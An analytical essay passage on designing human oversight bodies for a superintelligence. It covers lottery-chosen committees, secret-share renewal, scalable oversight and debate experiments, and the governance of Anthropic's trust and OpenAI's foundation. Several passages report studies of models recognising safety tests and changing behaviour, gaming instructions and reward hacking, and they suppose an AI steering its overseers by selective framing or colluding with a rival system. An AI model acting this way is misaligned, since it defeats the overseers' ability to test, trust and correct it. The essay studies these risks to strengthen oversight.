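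Two details are relevant to a lottery among people. Users must choose their secret keys well before the random number is drawn. Otherwise an attacker could generate keys until one of them won, much as an official who knew the winning numbers could arrange the list of candidates so that favored ones were chosen. The chance of selection is also proportional to the money a user holds, so opening a thousand accounts doesn't improve the odds. A human lottery would instead give everyone one ticket, so it would need a reliable way to stop people from entering twice.

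The committees are large because the draws are frequent. If honest users hold 80% of the money, an expected size of 2,000 keeps the chance that a step breaks the safety conditions to about five in a billion. The step that makes a decision final uses 10,000. Gilad and colleagues found that the required size rises rapidly as the honest share falls towards two-thirds, the minimum for their method. For the same reason, the panel had to grow from 105 to 450 members as the captured share moved closer to one half.

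According to *LaKSA* (2020), which proposes a rival system, Algorand's benchmark settings keep the chance of a safety failure below one in ten million over 1,000 rounds when attackers hold at most 20% of the money. A limit on the total risk across repeated draws suits an office with no end date, but how strict that limit is depends on the period it covers. At one round a minute, 1,000 rounds take less than 17 hours, and a risk of one in ten million in each such period would add up to about 0.5% over a century.

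Panel size also depends on what share of corrupt members the voting procedure can tolerate. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) assumes that attackers control a quarter of the network and aims to keep the chance of drawing a committee with too many corrupt members below about one in a million. That takes 80 members if the procedure works as long as fewer than half are corrupt, but more than 600 if it fails once a third are.

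All this assumes that attackers hold less than a third of the money. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) argues that this assumption protects less than it seems to. If the number of users has more than tripled since some earlier date, an attacker could corrupt everyone who was a user then and still control less than a third of today's users. The attacker could then use their keys to write a false history from that date onwards. Destroying old keys would prevent this. Retired overseers whose credentials still worked would create the same vulnerability.

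### New shares of an old secret

Algorand replaces the members so fast that an attacker cannot corrupt them in time. Another approach keeps the members and replaces what they hold. It began with *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991), which describes an attacker spreading through a network like a virus. Every machine may be infected at some time, but only a limited fraction at once, because the defenders find and clean infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones. Under these conditions, the network can still compute correctly.

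*Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) and *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea to secrets that several trustees guard together. Such a secret could be the master key for a shutdown command. Each trustee holds a share that reveals nothing by itself, but a set number of shares together reveal the key.

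For example, suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three trustees can recover it. The dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say 7 + 3*x*, and gives the trustees its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points fix the line and therefore the secret. To renew the shares, the trustees add a random line through zero, say 5*x*. The shares become 15, 23 and 31, and the secret is still 7. A thief who stole the first trustee's old share and the second trustee's new one would have the points (1, 10) and (2, 23). The line through them crosses the axis at −3, so the two stolen shares don't reveal the secret.

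Real systems do this with curves and very large numbers, and every trustee contributes part of the random change, so no one controls it alone. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last for five years. If the shares are renewed weekly, a thief must collect enough of them within a single week instead of over the full five years. Their method also lets honest trustees detect and rebuild damaged shares, and it works as long as attackers control fewer than half the trustees in each period.

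Ordinary rotation replaces credentials and members together, but share renewal lets a board make stolen credentials expire every week while its members stay for years and keep their experience. Renewal protects only against people who steal shares, because a corrupt trustee will take part in the renewal and hand over the new share as well.

### Who keeps the internet's root key?

A group of volunteers has been doing something similar since 2010. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and trust in those signatures depends on a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which administers the root, normally holds four ceremonies a year, in secure facilities in Virginia and California, where it uses the root key to sign the working keys for the next three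 months.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 cryptographic officers, seven for each facility, and seven recovery key share holders. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an officer brings the key to a safe deposit box that contains credentials for the signing, watches the ceremony and tells the wider internet community whether it went properly. A share holder keeps a smart card that would help unlock backups of the root key after a disaster. Each year, share holders must prove that their cards are safe, usually with a photograph of the card beside a secret phrase, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. If more than one card goes missing, IANA starts planning to divide the recovery key again.

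The volunteers put themselves forward rather than being drawn by lot, and IANA excludes anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the root. Four of the 21 who took office in 2010 are still on the list, and the other 17 served for about eleven years on average. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, which runs to July 2025, shows no more than two replacements at any ceremony. By the logic of the term-length model, such long service gives the volunteers plenty of experience but also leaves plenty of time for them to be captured.

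Its protection comes mostly from IANA broadcasting the ceremonies and publishing the scripts and logs, and from outside auditors reviewing IANA's controls. A cryptographic officer wrote for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years without any exception to the script. Small departures from procedure are evidently common, but observers can see them.

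IANA also renews the credentials by reissuing officers' and share holders' cards, destroying old hardware and generating new root keys. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, wrote in July 2026 that it had planned to change the root key every three years, but that the COVID-19 pandemic and a hardware upgrade had caused delays. The last change was in 2018, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 October 2026 as the expected date of the next. During the pandemic, IANA also signed nine months of working keys at a time instead of three. These decisions were reasonable and nothing suggests that they caused harm, but they show that a renewal schedule can slip by five years in a well-run institution even when no one is trying to obstruct it.

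The volunteers' work is also much simpler than an overseer's. They follow a script and do not have to judge whether signing is wise, and anyone with the right software can check the resulting signature.

### Where people differ from computers

Algorand can replace its committee at every step because members need no memory of earlier steps and any user's computer can do the work. Human overseers need time to learn, and in the term-length model, members who served for one week would average about 0.5% of full competence. Secret, single-use membership might suit a panel that answers one narrow question. But a body that investigates or deliberates has to meet, and the longer it meets, the more people will know who is on it.

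The methods for renewing shares assume that defenders can restart an infected machine with clean software and erase its old data. Nobody can reset a person who has accepted a bribe or come to believe a false story. The nearest equivalent is to find captured members and replace them. In the term-length model with a clean pool, if audits caught and replaced captured members at a rate of 40% a year, the captured share would never rise above 20%, even without term limits. But auditors can find a payment much more easily than a change of loyalty, and an overseer who has been misled may pass every test of honesty.

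Computer scientists can also state the limit on the attacker as a number. Buying a third of a currency would be expensive, and the purchases might be noticed. A panel of people has no similar protection, because telling a persuasive lie to 101 members takes about as much effort as telling it to 11.

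## What must the overseers of a superintelligence be able to judge?

Whether a persuasive lie would fool the overseers depends partly on what they have to decide. Choosing members by lot does little harm if their job is to say what people want, because ordinary citizens know that as well as anyone. It may do a great deal of harm if their job is to work out what is happening inside a machine far more intelligent than they are.

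### Dividing the work

| Task | Example of a question | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the mandate | May the system read private messages to prevent a pandemic? | Values |
| Approving irreversible actions | Should it release a virus that spreads immunity? | Values and general judgment, based on specialist facts |
| Checking that the system still follows its mandate | Did it conceal a failed test? | Specialist skill |
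| Holding the means of shutdown | Is this order genuine, and does it meet the written conditions? | General judgment and reliability |
| Auditing other overseers | Did a member take money from a company? | General judgment |

A mandate to prevent catastrophes has to specify what counts as one and how much privacy or freedom people would give up to avoid it. Engineering knowledge does not settle either question. The people who write the mandate would still want specialists to check the wording, because an order to minimise pandemic deaths could justify permanent quarantine if the system took it literally.

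Irreversible actions involve all three requirements. Suppose the system proposes to release a harmless virus that spreads from person to person and protects people against a deadly one. The overseers must make a value judgment about whether to accept a small risk to everyone in return for that protection. They need virologists to judge whether the risk is small, and the virologists might have little except the system's own analysis to go on. A sensible person with no training can still ask why the decision can't wait a month, or whether a reversible measure would do.

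The internet's root-key volunteers show that careful people can look after a key by following a script. Deciding when to shut down a superintelligence is harder, because the key-holders must rely on whoever can tell a malfunction from a false alarm. Auditing other overseers is the easiest task to give ordinary citizens, because it consists largely of the narrow factual questions that suit a jury.

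Most of this work doesn't require a computer scientist, but somebody must be able to find out what the system is doing. Otherwise the board can't assess a proposed action or know when to use the shutdown key. If this checking fails, the overseers will do their other tasks badly too, however wisely they choose their values.

### Does oversight require comparable minds?

Tony Rost imagines a superintelligent authority that human institutions must periodically renew. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. For the philosopher John Rawls, power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons that citizens can assess. For Philip Pettit, people are free only if they can contest the power that others have over them. Accountability requires someone who can examine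 what an official did, question the official about it and impose a penalty. All three require someone other than the person in power to understand enough to object.

A central bank meets this requirement even though few voters understand monetary policy. Legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is near the target, and they can question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Overseers who could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning would also be unable to judge its answers to their questions or tell when to object. Rost concludes that legitimacy, accountability and contestation would then fail together. This resembles correlated capture on a large panel, since three safeguards that depend on the same ability give little more protection than one.

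Rost distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to follow a system's reasoning. Opacity means that they lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. Its developer kept the method secret, but judges could in principle have understood it. Incomprehensibility means that people couldn't follow the reasoning even if they saw every step, because it is beyond human minds. Research into the inner workings of AI may remove opacity. Rost thinks incomprehensibility would require a new theory of legitimate government, and he expects it in a superintelligence, whose advantage comes from thinking in ways that humans can't.

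This may be too pessimistic, because people can often check an answer that they could not have found. A clerk with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out conditions under which a person could verify an AI's claims without seeing its reasoning. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those rates were at most 30% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 40% of the time, and ten independent rounds about once in 10,000. But the rounds would not be independent if the system had found a mistake that the person always makes. There is also no obvious check like multiplication for the claim that a new virus is safe.

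Rost also considers the objection that his argument is circular. On this objection, a system that by definition exceeds human understanding is bound to fail the standards he takes from democratic theory, which requires that citizens understand and contest power. He replies that the same standards give mixed verdicts on existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard of accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the standard of legitimacy. He adds that each failure should make us ask whether the arrangement or the theory is at fault, and that much of his aim is to expose the theory's hidden assumption.

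The reply shows that the standards don't rule out everything, but it only partly answers the objection. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it leaves overseers unable to keep the usual safeguards working, so those safeguards fail by definition when the gap is radical. Anyone designing a board needs to know whether the gap is radical for a particular system and task. It could be radical for inspecting the system's code but not for reviewing its budget.

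### Would experts be any better placed?

Choosing experts over ordinary citizens as overseers could still make sense even if a superintelligence were far ahead of everyone, because overseers would have to notice its bad advice, not outperform it. A modern chess engine beats grandmasters and club players alike, but a grandmaster is much better than a club player at understanding the engine's move once he has seen it.

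*Augmentation or erosion?* offers some evidence from medicine. In its experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better than the inexperienced ones but still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. Their share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, while the share among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

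In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists accept wrong AI advice more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Since a superintelligence's advice might be very hard to verify, experts would probably keep an advantage over other people but lose much of their ability to catch errors.

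They would also be experts in different things. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that specialists' fields keep getting narrower, so on the hardest problems a specialist may be able to say only that one option is wrong. That could still be useful to overseers, because a virologist who finds a fatal flaw in a plan can stop it without knowing the right plan.

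### Can a weaker judge pick the better argument?

Scalable oversight is the problem of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less capable judge decides who is right. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to sustain than to expose.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early debate experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates did not help judges in 2022. Later debates worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but the judge may have benefited mainly from the quotations.

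Two newer experiments tested people who began with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time.

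| Experiment | Help for the human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly beat a single adviser of doubtful honesty. When the lone adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment disputed a correct judgment, the judges kept it only 49.3% of the time. A board that got all its advice from one system would be in much the same position. But even the better results are modest, because each question had two possible answers and 57.6% is not far above guessing. With roughly a hundred judges in each condition, the margin of error was also about ten percentage points.

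Carro and colleagues also found that voting produced the highest accuracy and that discussion after the debate added nothing. This is a reason for a panel that must choose between two technical claims to vote straight after the debate.

Replacing human judges with weaker AI models gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one AI proposed answers to programming and logic problems, another criticised them and a weaker one judged. The critic helped only in the three of five pairings where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. These conditions make sense, but five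 pairings are too few to establish them as a rule.

Debate may also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. The researchers limited the critic to 150 words because in earlier trials it had learned to win by writing at great length.

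Simply giving people an AI assistant has worked less well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI was right most of the time and tested simple ways to help them judge its answers, none of which helped overall. People who did their own research online became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people voting in groups answered 49.9% of questions correctly and an AI answered 68.9%. Deferring to the people when the AI was unsure gave 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached about 78%. Dividing hard questions into smaller ones helped with some research and reading tasks but not with detecting deception, which is what overseers would most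 need to do.

Oversight also depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled chains in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. The first overseer and the final system were 400 Elo points apart, a gap that in chess would give the stronger player about ten points out of eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in computer code. Checking a superintelligence is more like finding a backdoor than judging a debate, and the success rates fell further as the systems became stronger.

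With numbers like these, a board should refuse any irreversible action it can't verify, at least when waiting is safe. In an emergency, refusing might be as irreversible as acting, and the board would have to either trust the system or risk ignoring it.

### Systems that recognise the test

It is already difficult to check systems that are not superintelligent. Developers put a model in artificial situations to see whether it breaks rules, but models increasingly recognise these situations as tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

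These six models respected warnings between 10 and 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use, the opposite of the usual fear that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. Many had apparently misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that they were meant to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The error was on the safe side here, but testers can't correct for it unless they can predict its direction.

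peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more familiar pattern in a quick experiment that the post itself calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2, a model made by Anthropic, took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt mentioned that the exercise measured its behaviour, the share fell to 7%. Its predecessor had barely changed. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models, which had shown almost no sign of recognising tests a few months earlier, were catching up with American ones.

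Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its instructions in 0.8% of tests by the security company Gray Swan, Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal. But a model that recognises tests could score low either because it behaves well or because it knows it is being tested.

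The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. It also describes using one advanced AI to monitor another as typical, so human overseers already depend on AI for part of the checking. They also depend on the developers, because much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

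### The system as permanent adviser

If members served staggered one-year terms, the average member would have six months' experience, while the system might have been running for twenty years. New members would ask it what the last board had decided and why. It would then play the same role as the permanent party official in Michels's account, or the experienced staff on whom term-limited legislators depend, but it would be much more capable. It could steer the board without lying, by choosing which facts to present most prominently. Even a well-meaning system could pass on its own mistakes this way, and no board member would remember enough to notice them.

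AI systems are already better than skilled people at changing minds, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts try to change people's views on British policy. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, they moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and an AI increased it by about 21p.

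The advantage seems to come from the amount of information an AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Listeners were poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims a speaker made was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up.

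These listeners were paid strangers who discussed policy for about 15 minutes, and an overseer would have more time and a stronger reason to check. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers questioned again five to ten months later. But that fading would be of little help to a board that votes an hour after its briefing, or whose members talk to the system every day.

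The board could require short briefings at a human pace, with a source for every claim. These rules would be easy to adopt, and the experiment suggests that they would remove much of the advantage. But the system could leave things out, and an AI under those limits was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

### Ways to depend on it less

Independent advisers could brief the board without using the system. They would be most useful where they could test a claim by other means, for instance by repeating an experiment in their own laboratory. The rule that Elasky and colleagues suggest is mildly encouraging, because it requires the critic to be better than the judge, but not better than the system under examination. However, their critic was the same model as the proposer, so their results don't show that a much weaker critic would help. The advisers would also need limited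 terms, ending at different times from the members', or the board might come to depend on permanent advisers instead of the system.

A rival system from another developer could argue against the first, giving the board a debate between equals. Rost thinks several systems that checked one another might at least avoid a single point of failure. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions that one AI judge had answered confidently but wrongly. The median verdict of three other models repeated the error on 82 of them.

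Using different models helps somewhat. When Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss a case, panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies got slightly worse. A board would therefore want evidence that a rival system makes different errors, not just that it comes from a different company. The board would also have to provide for the rival in the guardian's mandate, because a guardian ordered to suppress dangerous competitors might otherwise treat the rival as one. And two superintelligences might gain more by cooperating with each other than by exposing each other to the board.

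Overlapping terms are simpler. If nine members served for three years and three left each year, six would always have served the year before, and a newcomer could ask a colleague what had happened instead of asking the system. This would preserve knowledge of past events better than independent judgment, because members who had learned most of what they knew from the system would pass that on too.

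Written precedent would outlast any member's term. The board could record each decision, the reasons for it, what the system predicted and what happened. A new member might discover that the system was recommending something it had advised against four years earlier, and ask what had changed. The board could also assess the track record of the system's predictions without understanding how the system reached them. Rost considers a similar idea, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, the most promising route to legitimacy, but doubts that overseers could still judge the results once the system was shaping both events and the measures of its own success.

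A good record can mislead in another way. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began, and most kept trusting the product. Hundreds of accurate forecasts about small outbreaks would be weak evidence that a system would be honest in the one case where it had a reason to deceive. The board would also need to keep the archive where the system could not alter it, perhaps with copies in several countries. After twenty years the archive would be far too long for a new member to read in a month, and the obvious shortcut would be to ask for a summary from the same system the board oversees.

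## How are AI overseers chosen today, and what has been proposed?

Nobody oversees a superintelligence yet, but a few bodies already have some authority over the companies that hope to build one. Two of the most powerful are Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Members of both choose their own successors, which Michels would have expected to produce a closed group. Members of the public, sometimes chosen at random, have also had a say in AI governance, but only as advisers.

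### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors a strong reason to put shareholders first. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors a reason to consider everyone else as well. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

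Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected new trustees in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). They serve one-year terms, and Anthropic's account of the trust mentions no limit on the number of terms. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was one of the first trustees in 2023 and still chaired the trust in October 2026.

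Long tenure has not been the trust's main problem, though, because the other four original trustees had left by then. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Shah's colleagues as the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who had joined the trust in January, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Cuéllar may have been an independent trustee, but barring former trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years would reduce the temptation to please the company.

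The trustees' expertise has also changed. The original five included Paul Christiano, who had founded an AI alignment research organisation, but none of the four in October 2026 came from that field. After reading the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters less than it would if the trustees had to inspect models themselves, because their main job is to choose directors. But they also need to know when those directors have made a bad decision about safety.

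### Does the trust control Anthropic?

The trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

The trust may not be able to choose even four directors on its own. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects only three by itself. It nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders expect to control. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If this is right, the trust needs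 the founders' cooperation to get a majority, although the founders are among the people it is supposed to check.

An empty seat can also shift control. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined it, as Anthropic announced at the time. One of those appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. The trust therefore went without its majority for more than four months. It had chosen three of the six remaining directors, shareholders had chosen the other three, and Dario Amodei could normally break a tie.

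Anthropic's seven co-founders gained power as the company prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first gave the founders no special share, while a later one gave them a single share, held through a jointly owned company, with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no expiry date. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the share. The share carries no vote on the trust's directors, but it decides elections for the other directors.

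Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which should keep experienced people on the board. But companies used to favour staggered boards mainly as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace all the directors at once. Shareholders trying to replace a captured board would face the same delay.

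NPR reports that dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, said that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model. Both groups would have money at stake. After the share sale, each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion, and employees together held about $232 billion. Any one founder could save the trust by refusing to dissolve it, but the unanimity rule offers no protection if all seven agree to do so.

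Outsiders have had trouble assessing any of this. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The trust agreement was still secret in October 2026, so loops could only presume that it gave shareholders a way to dissolve the trust.

There is little evidence of what the trust would do in a serious dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay the model's release, but that they had felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. To be an effective check, the trust must be able to restrain the founders when they disagree with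 it, and preferably when a competitor is ahead.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's arrangement is simpler on paper. A reorganisation in October 2025 gave the non-profit OpenAI Foundation the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's own directors choose who joins them. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. This power is more direct than any held by Anthropic's trustees.

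But when the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee.

Formal power to remove a leader may not be enough, as an earlier OpenAI board had found. In November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had clear legal authority to do so, but they could not run the company without its employees, nearly all of whom threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors then left the board. Mass resistance, which brought down Burkina Faso's president, in this case protected the man whom the overseers were trying to remove.

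### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company and examine its models. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will do this whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Embedded evaluators could see far more than trustees who rely on briefings from management. Their independence will depend on who picks them, who can end their access and whether they can publish without permission. If the company decides all three, the evaluators will have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

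Evaluators can have some influence by publishing their findings. NPR describes a November 2026 assessment in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI tools to help its researchers. A board of overseers would want to know this, but METR cannot make a company act on it. Experts told NPR that society still relies heavily on AI executives to make the important decisions about the risks of their own products.

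### What the public has had a say in

So far, randomly selected panels have given advice about AI, usually on how it should behave or what governments should do about it. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing AI and wrote recommendations for European policy. The panel reported to politicians, who did not have to follow its advice.

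Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, ran a larger exercise in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. This "community forum" brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave, including how far they should imitate humans. Participants answered the same questions before and after their discussions, as the Texas electricity customers had. Meta chose the subject and could decide what to do with the results.

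Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to produce a version based on public input. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers chose the participants to resemble the population, rather than by a lottery open to everyone. They also kept some control over the text, since they removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest as principles.

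About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. When Anthropic trained a small model on each, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, which millions of people used. However, Anthropic chose the principle itself and could have adopted none.

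None of these groups could require a developer to follow its decisions. A legislature could make such a group's decisions binding by passing a law, and a company could do so by signing a contract.

### The case for an expert board

Meta has already signed that kind of contract with its Oversight Board, a body of experts that can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes it as the only AI ethics board whose decisions bind a company. However, those binding decisions cover posts, not the release of AI models. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, who appoint the board's members. A committee of the board selects new members, and the public can suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms and can renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. Anthropic's account of its trust includes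 no such limit.

Schuett and colleagues use this and other examples to work out how an ethics board could reduce the risks from advanced AI. They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and they prefer members with enough time to examine individual cases. Such members are hard to find because people with the right knowledge are scarce and usually have other jobs. In their view, a board should be able to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and never for a decision the member made.

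Schuett and colleagues also think a board would be more independent if it chose its own new members, because otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction. This would help protect the board from the company, but it would not stop the board from becoming a closed group. The two options they discuss for later appointments are selection by the board and selection by the company's directors, whereas a lottery would take the choice away from both.

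These boards' histories suggest that their members' qualifications are seldom the main problem. Google closed its advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about two members. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Public resignations embarrass a company but also remove critics from its board.

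A board outside the company with a binding contract would be stronger, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one because it would reduce their own power. The main gap in their approach is that, even with such a contract, a company that ignored a ruling would at worst be liable for breaking it. A developer that expected to gain a trillion dollars from releasing a model might consider the damages worth paying.

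### Drawing the ethics board by lot

Conti and Seele (2023), in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, start from a more hostile view of these boards. They cite complaints of "ethicswashing", in which a company sets up a board or publishes principles to improve its image without changing anything of substance. They think earlier remedies failed to deal with the systemic causes because those remedies were top-down and relied on experts.

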